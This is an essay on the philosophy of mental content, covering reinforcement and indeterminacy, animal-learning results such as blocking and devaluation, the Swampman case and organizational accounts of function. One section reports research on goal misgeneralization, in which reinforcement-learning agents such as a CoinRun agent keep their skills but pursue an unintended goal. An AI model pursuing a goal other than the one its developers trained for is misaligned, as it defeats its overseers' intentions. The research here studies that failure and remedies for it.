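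New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) point out that a model can coin a name for something that had none and keep using it. No earlier speaker used that name, so no chain of earlier uses connects the model to the thing. If the name refers from its first use, something other than its history of use must explain why, and the obvious candidates are the user's intentions and the model's own states.

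## What exactly does reinforcement make a state represent? (1984 onwards)

The bird in the aviary pecks at red pellets because pecking brought food when its visual state C occurred. If the red pellets are also round and the foul-tasting grey ones are cubes, several accounts of what C represents fit the bird's history equally well.

Every pellet that fed the bird was red, round and edible, so C could be about any of these properties or a combination of them. Light from the pellet reached the bird's eye, and nutrients later reached its blood, so C could also be about the light, the pellet or the nourishment, much as a language model's states might be about text or about the world. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls the problem of correlated properties *vertical* indeterminacy and the problem of the causal chain *horizontal* indeterminacy. Perhaps C is closer to an instruction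 to peck than to a description. It could also be both at once, which is how Millikan understands many simple signals.

Reward alone can't determine which of these descriptions is correct. If the bird ate forty red pellets, those same pellets were also round and nourishing. Whichever description we use, the rewards came at the same moments and strengthened the connection between C and pecking by the same amount.

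### Pulling properties apart

A trainer can do better by adding good-tasting red cubes and foul-tasting grey balls. The table shows what the bird would do under each of four pecking rules.

| Stage | Object | Result of pecking | Peck if red | Peck if round | Peck if red and round | Peck if red or round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red ball | Food | Peck | Peck | Peck | Peck |
| 1 | Grey cube | Foul taste | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
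| 2 | Red cube | Food | Peck | Leave | Leave | Peck |
| 2 | Grey ball | Foul taste | Leave | Peck | Leave | Peck |

In the first stage, a bird following any of the four rules gets all the food and avoids all the foul pellets. In the second, only a bird following "peck if red" does. If the bird starts pecking at red cubes and leaving grey balls alone, its state now controls pecking because of colour rather than shape, and the rewards explain why.

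But red and edible still coincide in every row. The trainer could dye some foul pellets red, and the bird might then find another sign of food, such as smell, or keep pecking at red things because enough of them are still food. Neither outcome would give the bird a history in which reward came without food, because the reward was food. So training can show that roundness is irrelevant, but it can't separate edibility from reward in the same way. The table also leaves out the light at the bird's eye, and it doesn't show whether C describes or directs.

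Learning and natural selection can each distinguish two properties only if the properties sometimes occur apart, the animal can detect the difference, and the difference affects what happens to it. An experimenter can combine colours and shapes at will, whereas the frog's ancestors had to deal with whatever specks their pond contained. This is only a difference of degree, because natural selection could have separated shape from size if many ponds had held poisonous specks that differed from flies in shape. Learning therefore doesn't necessarily make content more precise than evolution does, and one short life may well contain fewer such contrasts than thousands of generations do.

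Dretske hoped that learning would help with the causal chain in another way. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacteria will lead them up to their deaths. They have made a mistake if their magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. A second sense, such as sensitivity to light, would not settle what the function is, because it could then be to indicate *magnetic north or dim light*.

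This is why Dretske turned to animals that can keep learning new signs, but philosophers still dispute whether that helps. At any given time, such an animal has learned a limited number of signs, so its history so far fits the claim that its state just represents the presence of any one of those signs. To rule this out, Dretske has to appeal to signs the animal would learn in other circumstances, but a similar appeal to what would have happened caused trouble for his account of the learning period.

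### Blocking

The trials in the table treat each reward as equally instructive. Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that what an animal learns from a trial depends on what it has already learned. His rats pressed a lever for food while a signal sometimes warned them of a shock. A frightened rat presses less, so Kamin measured fear by the ratio

presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in an equal period before it)

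A ratio of 0.5 means no fear of the signal, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing. One group of rats had eight trials in which a noise and a light came on together before the shock. When Kamin then presented the light alone, their ratio was about 0.05. Another group first had sixteen trials in which the noise alone preceded the shock, and then the same eight trials with both. Their ratio for the light was about 0.45, so they hardly feared it. The earlier learning about the noise had *blocked* learning about the light.

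Kamin proposed that animals learn when something surprises them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. In simplified form, the change in a signal's strength on each trial is

Δ*V* = *k*(λ − total *V*)

where λ is the greatest strength that the shock can support, total *V* is the combined strength of all the signals present, and *k* sets the speed of learning. With λ = 1 and *k* = 0.2, sixteen trials bring the noise to about 0.97. The eight trials with both signals then add only about 0.01 to the light. Without the earlier trials, the light would have reached about 0.49.

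This is a problem for a simple reading of Dretske's account. The light indicated the shock perfectly, and the shock mattered to the rat, yet the rat's state for the light gained almost no control over its behaviour. Recruitment seems to require an indicator that tells the animal something it could not already predict. (Like the *Aplysia* results, this strictly concerns classical conditioning.)

Blocking can also achieve some of what the second stage in the table does. If a bird first learns to eat red pellets of every shape and later meets only red balls, roundness should gain little control. A second bird, now in an identical aviary, may depend on both colour and roundness if it has only ever met red balls. But this shows only which of the animal's states gains control, not whether the rat's state for the noise is about the noise, the approaching shock or the vibration in its ear.

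The evidence for blocking is also more mixed than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments that failed to produce it. Other researchers have found that rats may begin to fear the blocked light after repeatedly hearing the noise without a shock. Those rats had apparently learned something about the light without acting on it, which would make fear an imperfect guide to what an animal encodes.

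### Devaluation

Blocking concerns the signals that come before a response, whereas Adams and Dickinson (1981) investigated what rats learn about a response's results. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, with the lever removed, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets from the lever and others ill after eating the free ones. When they put the lever back, it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets from the lever pressed it less than the others did.

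Thorndike's law of effect, taken strictly, doesn't predict this. If reward only strengthens a connection between a situation and a movement, both groups had equally strong connections, and no new consequence of pressing had weakened either one. The rats must have encoded something about which food pressing produced. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) confirmed this within single animals. Their rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After the experimenters made one food unpleasant, the rats mostly avoided the action that had produced it.

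So the state behind the rat's pressing is about something more specific than reward in general, though it is harder to say how specific. The illness did not change the pellets' nutrients, which suggests that the rat was working for something it could recognise by taste and not for nourishment. But the illness may also have given the rat evidence that the pellets no longer did it any good.

The result also depends on the amount of training. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned a hundred rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned five hundred kept pressing. More reward had apparently turned an action aimed at a particular food into a habit that no longer depended on it. This is awkward for any theory on which further reinforcement simply makes a state's content more definite.

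### Four proposed solutions

Millikan bases a state's content on the needs of the mechanism that uses it. In the bird, this mechanism is whatever controls pecking, and it succeeded in the past when there was food in front of the bird. Light on the retina did not nourish the bird, so C is not about the light. Artiga accepts this solution to the problem of the causal chain but argues that it leaves the problem of correlated properties. The pellet was nutritious, free of poison and small enough to swallow, and all of these properties help explain why pecking succeeded.

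The appeal to needs can also give strange results. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy seeing red and therefore climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the kimu's ability to detect red only for that reason. On Millikan's account, the state that sends a kimu uphill means that there are no snorf about, even if the kimu would not recognise a snorf in front of it. Millikan accepts this consequence, but an account based on learning could avoid it. If a kimu learned to climb because seeing red was rewarding, the learned state would be about red, whatever evolution had favoured.

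Neander looks instead at the information that the senses use. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that the eye never had. Neander excludes light at the eye from what is represented because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. She meant this as a theory of sensory states with evolved functions, but it extends naturally to recruitment by reward. C would then mean that there is something red there. The drawback is that the bird would be right about the red glass bead, and wrong only if, say, odd lighting made a grey pellet produce C.

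Artiga starts from the properties that explain the user's success and asks which of them best explains why the others occur together. A dragonfly's prey may be small, winged and nutritious. Being a mosquito explains all three, whereas being small doesn't explain being nutritious. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the dragonfly's state would therefore represent a mosquito. Because they also eat aphids and leafhoppers, Artiga accepts that the content is *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, and so on for their other prey.

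This proposal works well for a wild bird that learns to eat one species of berry, because being that kind of berry explains why the food is red, round and edible. It works less well in the aviary, where the pellets' redness and edibility don't explain each other. The pellets have both properties because an experimenter dyed the food, and the experimenter's decision is not one of the properties that helped the bird. If no property explains the others, the content seems to be the whole list, *small, red, edible, unpoisoned pellet*. Artiga rejects contents of this kind when other philosophers propose them.

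The last option is to accept some indeterminacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman (2021) argues that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is mild, like the vagueness of an ordinary word, and that there are good reasons to think it does not spread to human beliefs. This seems the most reasonable view of the bird. If its history never separated redness from edibility, and nothing it does requires a finer distinction, there may be no fact about which of the two C represents, and so no fact about whether the bird is wrong about the bead. The bird could still make errors. If a blow to the head produced C in an empty aviary, C would be false on either interpretation. Rats that distinguish between two foods when choosing what to do give us more reason to look for a precise content, at least for their goals.

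### Values, policies and instructions

In computing, reinforcement learning uses two kinds of state that make the distinction between describing and directing easier to see. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *value* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation *s*, usually counting later rewards for less:

*V*(*s*) = expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

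Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 unit on the third step, the situation's value is 0.81.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue that such values represent expected reward rather than any feature of the environment. What counts as a reward depends on the organism. Sugar usually rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, and it rewards a hungry monkey more than a full one. They conclude that the question of whether a reward signal is about glucose or grapefruit doesn't arise. They also hold that we should judge these states by how well they help maximise reward, not by whether they are true.

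A value can't distinguish two equally rewarding foods, so a stored value is not enough to explain devaluation. If the rat had stored only a high value for pressing the lever, becoming ill away from the lever would not have changed that value. The rat also needs something like what Rusanen and colleagues call a forward model, which predicts what will follow from an action. If the model predicts that pressing will bring a food the rat now dislikes, the rat can immediately press less.

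Their claim about truth seems too strong. If a program gives a situation a value of 0.81 but the rewards that follow are worth only 0.2 on average, the estimate is too high, and the learning procedure will lower it. The estimate therefore has a standard of correctness, although that standard concerns future reward rather than pellets.

A policy is more like a set of instructions, and it is less clear that instructions inside an animal represent anything. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes representations from mere *triggers*. A motor neuron, for example, makes a muscle contract when it fires, but we gain nothing by saying that the neuron represents the command to contract. On Ward's account, a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help to bring about that outcome through different behaviours. For example, a state in a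 monkey's premotor cortex leads to grasping through different movements for objects of different shapes. The state need not actually produce different movements, as long as it would if, for instance, the monkey lost a finger.

If C can produce only one fixed pecking movement, it is a trigger by this test and has no directive content. If C can get the bird to the pellet in different ways, such as by walking, flying or pushing a leaf aside, it may represent getting the pellet. The test might also explain what changes when rats overlearn. The rat can still press the lever with either paw, so its habit may still be directed at pressing the lever, though no longer at the food.

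Ward admits that the test depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. A heart beats at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these are different behaviours, the heart might represent the circulation of the blood. We could divide up behaviour to suit the purposes of the explanation, but then a state would be a representation only relative to those purposes. In a tradition going back to Lewis, a signal is an instruction when its receiver always responds in the same way. By that standard, a fixed connection between C and pecking makes C purely directive, whereas by Ward's it prevents C from being a directive representation at all. Ward replies that earlier writers assumed that a signal represents something and asked only what kind of content it has. That explains why the two standards differ, but not which one we should use.

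### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment with a computer game made the problem of correlated properties famous in AI research. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

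The training resembles the first stage in the table, with the coin and the right-hand end of the level in place of red and round. If the agent's states have content at all, the theories disagree about what that content is. Theories that appeal to what explained past success favour the coin, because only the coin brought reward, and they imply that the agent was mistaken when it ran past the coin. Theories that appeal to the information the agent used favour the end of the level, and they imply that it was not mistaken.

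Another test suggests that reinforcement may make different parts of the same agent represent different things. One part of the network chose actions and another estimated value. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The same rewards had apparently tied the value estimates to the wall and the actions to moving right.

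Coin counts alone can hide all this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the standard agent may have just bumped into the coin on the way.

The remedy was to add something like the second stage of the table. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

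Later work described this ambiguity more precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same actions throughout training but very different ones elsewhere, training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed that this can happen even if the goals sometimes call for different actions during training. Suppose a simulated mouse can earn at most 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in a proportion α of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner has an average score at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the mouse's average is within ε of the best possible, and α is no greater than ε, training can stop with a mouse that ignores the cheese.

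In their experiments, ordinary training succeeded only when the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10 per cent of mazes. Methods that give the agent more practice on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score succeeded with 1 per cent. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

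Some failures that look similar are probably of another kind. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. Researchers could see from the tree, before they moved the goal, that the agent had not learned to look for it. When they moved the goal, the agent got stuck. On Langosco and colleagues' distinction, that looks more like a loss of ability than the pursuit of a different goal.

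When the rewards in training do not distinguish between two properties, the learner's own tendencies determine which one it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases they counted, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over a hundred agents to find coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

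Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then another. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This closely resembles blocking, and their model of it draws on Rescorla's work on animal learning. Reversing the order of the two objects could change an agent's final preferences, even though it had been rewarded for the same objects. So if reinforcement does fix content, we need to know both what the learner was rewarded for and in what order to work out what that content is.

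## Swampman and functions without history (1987 onwards)

The theories described so far make content depend on the past, whether of a species, an animal or a word. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell that anything has happened.

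Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by his words and have no thoughts. Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and his "house" would be only a noise, because he had never learned to use it for houses. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. They argue that if Swampman sees an alligator and backs away, he surely thinks there is an alligator in front of him, so content can't depend on history. The case has become the best-known objection to teleosemantics.

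Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that she cared about her double's lack of ancestors, while Davidson was more concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past. Swampman lacks both, so a theory that bases content on learning as well as evolution still faces the objection. Suppose lightning produced a copy of the bird that has learned to peck at red pellets. The copy would peck at the same things and eat just as well, but no reward would ever have strengthened a connection in its brain.

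Learning may limit how long the problem lasts. Davidson remarked in a footnote that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the right causal history. On Papineau's account, the copied bird's states could start to acquire content once pecking had brought it some food. Millikan and Neander disagree, because they think learning depends on capacities that evolution has already given a function. Lalor (1998) reports in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that Neander thought Swampman could only "replica-learn". Lalor thinks content could arise within a single act. If a fly buzzes around Swampman and he keeps waving at it because it is there, then on Lalor's view the states controlling his hand are already about the fly. But Lalor grants that Swampman's states are about nothing at the instant he appears.

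### Replies in defence of history

Lalor illustrates the defenders' main argument with a heart attack. Suppose lightning makes a copy of a man who is having a heart attack because of a blocked artery. The man's heart is malfunctioning because it is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. The copy's heart is in the same condition, but it did not evolve to do anything, so on the selected-effects account it can't be malfunctioning. If Swampman's brain has no functions either, nothing in it can be a mistake, and so nothing in it has content.

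This follows from the theory, but anyone who thinks the copy needs an ambulance will see it as a further objection. Neander replied that biologists already classify organisms by descent, so they would not count Swampman as human. Millikan thought this needed a deeper justification, since philosophers might be using "human" differently from biologists. She based one on what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble each other for a reason, so we can learn about some by studying others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs' genes are copied from those of shared ancestors.

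Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same internal structure. From Swampman, one could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But you and Swampman do not belong to any such kind. You resemble Davidson because of common descent, and Swampman resembles him by coincidence, so no single science covers all three of you. Millikan grants that if humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. But she says this is only a logical consequence, and that no empirical connection links Swampman to humans in general. Her reply doesn't seem enough to exclude him from psychology. An explanation of how Davidson's visual system detects edges would also be true of Swampman, for the same reasons.

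Millikan has a better argument against the idea that Swampman's present dispositions could give his thoughts content. The thought that Davidson's wife would cause him to have would also be caused by a lookalike in Australia if she moved to Berkeley, and a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland would make him think "rabbit". To exclude the lookalike and the mechanical rabbit, we need to know which possible circumstances count. Perhaps only normal ones do, but Swampman's concepts, unlike Davidson's, did not develop in any circumstances that could determine what is normal. Fodor had used much the same reasoning against Dretske when he asked what would have happened if a chaffinch had appeared during the lessons about robins. Millikan's argument suggests that, even if Swampman had thoughts, it would be indeterminate what many of them were about, because he has no history.

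Papineau argues in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001) that the Swampman case is irrelevant. He says teleosemantics is a scientific claim about what beliefs actually are, like the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine a world where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the rivers and quenches thirst, but this doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. In the same way, teleosemantics isn't refuted by our being able to imagine something without a history that behaves as if it had beliefs. Teleosemantics would be false if there were many real Swampmen, but there aren't any.

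Papineau came to this view after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swampmen and eat them. It clearly wouldn't be, and the obvious explanation is that they could make plans and form relationships. Papineau replied that we care morally about whether something plays the role of a belief, not about what fills that role in our world. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an imaginary desert would be just as grateful for XYZ, a different substance that plays the role of water, as for water itself.

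If only real cases matter, critics can look for some, and in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) sets out to rebuild the objection using only organisms that exist. The natural candidates are organisms with useful new traits that selection has not yet had time to favour. Appealing to learning helps more with these organisms than with Swampman. If a mutation gives an animal a new sensory state, the animal can soon learn from the results of acting on it, so the state can acquire a function without many generations of selection.

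Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Chemists identify water with H₂O because being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but chemists don't identify it that way because this property doesn't explain its behaviour. A brain state's history of selection seems more like the second property, since what the state does now depends on its present structure.

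In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) replies that the essence of a kind only has to explain why its typical features occur together. Animals that represent things tend to share several features. They can recognise a leopard, for example, from different angles and in different light, and conditioning adjusts their responses. These features occur together because similar selection pressures produced them in each case, not because the animals inherited them from one common ancestor. Complex eyes alone have evolved dozens of times. Papineau concludes that selection is the essence of representation, just as it is the essence of being an *aerial insectivore*, such as a swallow, bat or dragonfly.

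This answers Schulte's claim that the essence has to be internal. It is less clear that whatever explains a pattern across many animals must also be present in each of them. If lightning created a swallow that caught flies in midair, it would be odd to deny that the bird was an aerial insectivore. Papineau also concedes that history adds little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that philosophers can usefully study representation without considering its history.

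### What scientists do

Neuroscientists and psychologists rarely investigate the evolutionary history of a brain state before saying what it represents. *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* treats this as a serious mismatch between teleosemantics and the sciences it is meant to support. If we sent Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another without telling the researchers which was which, both teams could map their subject's memory and vision equally well, and their models would predict his behaviour equally well.

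A teleosemanticist can reply that people could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry, so scientists may be identifying representations by their usual signs without knowing what makes them representations. That explains why the researchers don't look into history, but not why their models would work just as well for Swampman if representation depended on history.

Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard made a related complaint in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002). They argued that if a heart's function depends only on the past, attributing that function to it doesn't describe what it now does for the body. They called such functions *epiphenomenal* because they make no difference to how anything works. In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) argues, much as Dretske did with the frog, that the history of a population can't explain how an individual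 develops its traits. Learned functions escape Rama's criticism, but Christensen and Bickhard's complaint still applies to them, because the copied bird has the original's wiring without its history of rewards.

*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* keeps selection but removes the history, proposing that a trait's function is what it is now under selection pressure to do. Swampman's heart would have a function at once, because he would die if it pumped badly. For a learned state, the relevant pressure is whatever currently pushes the learner towards some responses and away from others. The abstract extends this to the training of neural networks, which raises the question of whether a language model that got its weights by accident could have inner representations. But a selection pressure depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances, so the proposal also needs a way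 to choose which circumstances are relevant.

### Functions from self-maintenance

Christensen and Bickhard's alternative was to explain functions by what keeps a system going. Bickhard's simplest example is a candle flame. A flame stays hot enough to keep the wax burning, melts and vaporises more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. In these ways it helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. A flame can't do anything different when the wax runs low, but a bacterium can respond to changes in its food supply. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and when the concentration falls it tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

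Bickhard developed this idea into a theory of representation called *interactivism*. He held that representation begins with an organism's anticipations of what it can do and what will follow, rather than with inner copies of outside things. Swimming on helps keep the bacterium alive only if certain conditions hold, such as the substance ahead being food. Bickhard calls these conditions *dynamic presuppositions*. If the substance is saccharin, the presupposition is false and the bacterium has made an error. More complex animals can sometimes detect such errors themselves by noticing that an action did not have the expected result. Bickhard considers this a major advantage over teleosemantics, because a frog cannot check its state against the history of its species.

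Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) gave the most detailed account of functions along these lines, in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. A part's *organizational function* is its present contribution to maintaining the system that in turn maintains the part. On their definition, a type of trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
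2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is *differentiated*, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The third condition excludes parts of a flame. Many chemicals take part in the burning, but they all contribute to a single pattern, so they have no separate jobs. A living cell, by contrast, produces parts with different jobs. Its membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins.

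A later version of the theory, by Montévil and Mossio (2015), relies on *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a structure that affects a process but stays the same during the process, as a pipe does when it directs water. One constraint depends on another if the second affects a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it.

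The heart belongs to such a set. It changes little as it pumps blood, but over weeks and months its tissue wears out, and the body can repair it only with the help of other organs.

| Constraint | What it affects | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | The flow of blood | Oxygen from the lungs and nutrients from the gut |
| Lungs | The exchange of gases | Blood from the heart and nutrients from the gut |
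| Gut | The absorption of food | Blood from the heart and oxygen from the lungs |

The heart's function is to pump blood, because this is how it helps maintain the body that maintains it. Its thumping noise doesn't help maintain the body, so making the noise isn't a function. Oxygen and nutrients are not constraints, because the body uses them up. None of this depends on where the heart came from, so Swampman's heart has the same function as Davidson's.

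Mossio and colleagues were writing about functions in general, but one can extend the reasoning to a state that guides action. In the bird, it would go like this:

1. A circuit in the bird's brain produces the state C when a red pellet is in view, and C makes the bird peck.
2. If there is a pellet there, the bird gets food.
3. The bird's body uses the food to maintain itself, including the circuit.
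4. The circuit therefore has the function of directing pecking towards food.
5. If a red glass bead produces C, the bird pecks and gets nothing. The action has failed to contribute to the bird's maintenance, so C was in error.

The copied bird would make the same error. This account therefore gives the answer about Swampman that most people want. It also gives a learned state a function without requiring learning to be a kind of selection.

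One wasted peck doesn't threaten the bird's existence, however. Suppose that it needs *m* units of energy a day and makes *n* pecks, each of which costs *c* units. If a proportion *p* of its pecks find a pellet worth *g* units, it can keep going as long as

*n*(*p* · *g* − *c*) ≥ *m*

If the bird pecks 60 times, uses 0.1 units per peck, gains 5 from each pellet and needs 100 to survive, about 36 per cent of its pecks must succeed. It could therefore be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time and still survive. A theory of content needs a standard for each peck, and survival sets one only for the bird's pecking as a whole. Mossio and colleagues assign functions to types of trait, so a defender could say that C is wrong on a particular occasion if it fails to do what states of its type do when they help to maintain the bird. That is reasonable, but the relevant successes will mostly be in the past.

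### Too many functions, and too little content

Justin Garson argues that closure of constraints occurs in many simple systems that are clearly not alive, so the theory implies that functions are almost everywhere. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* replies that his objection treats the theory as a definition of life, when it is a very general model that biologists can apply in different ways. This reply may be adequate for biology, but it is less useful for a theory of content, which has to settle whether a given state has a function.

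Tumours raise a related difficulty for organizational theories. A growing tumour causes new blood vessels to form, and these help to maintain the tumour and to kill the patient. Defenders of the theories can say that the vessels have a function in the tumour and not in the patient, which seems harmless for blood vessels. But a mental state that belonged to two such systems might be correct relative to one and mistaken relative to the other.

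Precise contents are also hard to derive from survival. Nourishment maintains the bird, so C should be about nourishing things, and the theory seems unable to explain how C could be about red ones. Human beliefs are even harder to explain this way, because a false belief about the date of a battle may have no effect on how long someone lives, and a smoker's accurate belief about where to find cigarettes may shorten his life.

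Bickhard can reply that an anticipation is much more specific than survival. The bird anticipates a certain taste if it pecks here, and a child who sees a toy block anticipates many possible results of pushing, turning and dropping it. This allows for more specific contents, but then the expected result makes the anticipation right or wrong, and the anticipation's contribution to survival no longer matters much. A theorist would also have to explain why a state counts as anticipating one result and not another. Nicholas Shea avoids some of these difficulties by treating persistence as only one of several sources of functions.

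### Is the organizational account historical?

Some traits do nothing to maintain the animal that has them. Artiga and Martínez discuss the example of a donkey's semen in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* (2016). The donkey would live just as long without it, so it has no function by the organizational theory's original definition. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno had already extended the theory to such traits in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), by counting contributions to an organization that continues from parents to offspring.

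Artiga and Martínez argue that this extension brings history back. They reason as follows:

1. Semen contributes to maintaining a lineage of donkeys, by helping donkeys to reproduce.
2. The lineage produces and maintains semen, because each donkey comes from earlier ones.
3. But this donkey's semen hasn't yet helped to produce anything. It exists because semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce.
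4. So its function depends on what earlier semen did, as on the selected-effects account.

In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido reply that this misunderstands closure. They argue that closure is a pattern of mutual dependence, which one can describe without reference to time, rather than a sequence of events in which one thing produces the next. They also deny that the relevant system is the lineage. On this view, semen has its function because of its place in the pattern, regardless of what happened to the donkey's ancestors.

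The reply is coherent, but it makes the theory more abstract. If the pattern has no dates, something else must determine which particular things belong to it. A sterile donkey's semen is an awkward case because it never contributes to reproduction, so it seems to belong only because it is the same type of thing as semen that does. Biologists usually decide whether things are of the same type by their descent. The bird is an easier case because its pecking helps to maintain the bird itself, but the same problem would arise for a state that leads it to feed its chicks.

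### A dilemma for theories without history

In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that theories of content without history face a common problem. His main targets are Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay. Schroeder holds that a part gets its function from a process that regulates it, as the body regulates its temperature. Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would increase the organism's *inclusive fitness*, which includes the reproductive success of its relatives. The argument goes like this:

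1. *Both theories require certain dispositions.* For Schroeder, whatever produces a representation must tend to change it when it doesn't match the world. For Nanay, whatever uses a representation must tend to increase fitness when the representation carries the right information.
2. *What these systems do depends on the rest of the body and on the surroundings.* A visual system can't correct anything in the dark, and a healthy brain can't find food if the animal's legs are broken.
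3. *So the actual body and surroundings either help to determine whether the system has the disposition, or they don't.* A knight in armour isn't vulnerable, because the armour takes the disposition away. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because the film only stops it from dissolving. What matters for the sugar is how it would behave in standard conditions.
4. *If they do, content is too easy to lose.* A blindfold would deprive visual states of their content, yet people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a sheltered breeding programme might be unable to act, because nothing it did would affect its fitness.
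5. *If they don't, the theory has to say which conditions are standard.* Hundertmark thinks the plausible answer is that everything must be working as designed, and that in biology "design" refers to past selection.
6. *So content is either too fragile or dependent on history after all.*

The fourth premise seems right. The fifth is easier to dispute, since we can say when sugar would dissolve without knowing how it was made. Hundertmark accepts that someone might find standard conditions that don't involve history, but he thinks defenders need to explain what they are.

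Organizational theorists could naturally say that conditions are standard when an organism's parts are able to maintain one another, although Hundertmark doesn't discuss this proposal. But a blindfolded man can live for years if other people feed him, so the proposal doesn't exclude the blindfold. One could add that sight must be contributing to his survival. But pecking at beads would contribute to the bird's survival if the beads were hollow and full of seed, so C might be about beads unless something rules out those conditions. This is Millikan's problem about present dispositions again, and it seems to be the most serious difficulty for theories that don't appeal to history.

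Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to make content depend on what a type of state usually does, regardless of what is happening to a particular example. Gualtiero Piccinini takes this approach. On The Brains Blog, he and Hanzhe Dong defend a *goal-contribution* account, on which a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals. The four goals they list are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Organisms in a given population must achieve these goals for the population to continue, but the goals are not purposes that anyone has in mind.

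Because reproduction is on the list, a donkey's semen has a function without appeal to lineages or closure. A mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar can also have a function before selection has favoured it. The requirement of regularity excludes lucky accidents. Suppose a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office. The headache saves her life, but headaches don't regularly save lives, so that isn't their function.

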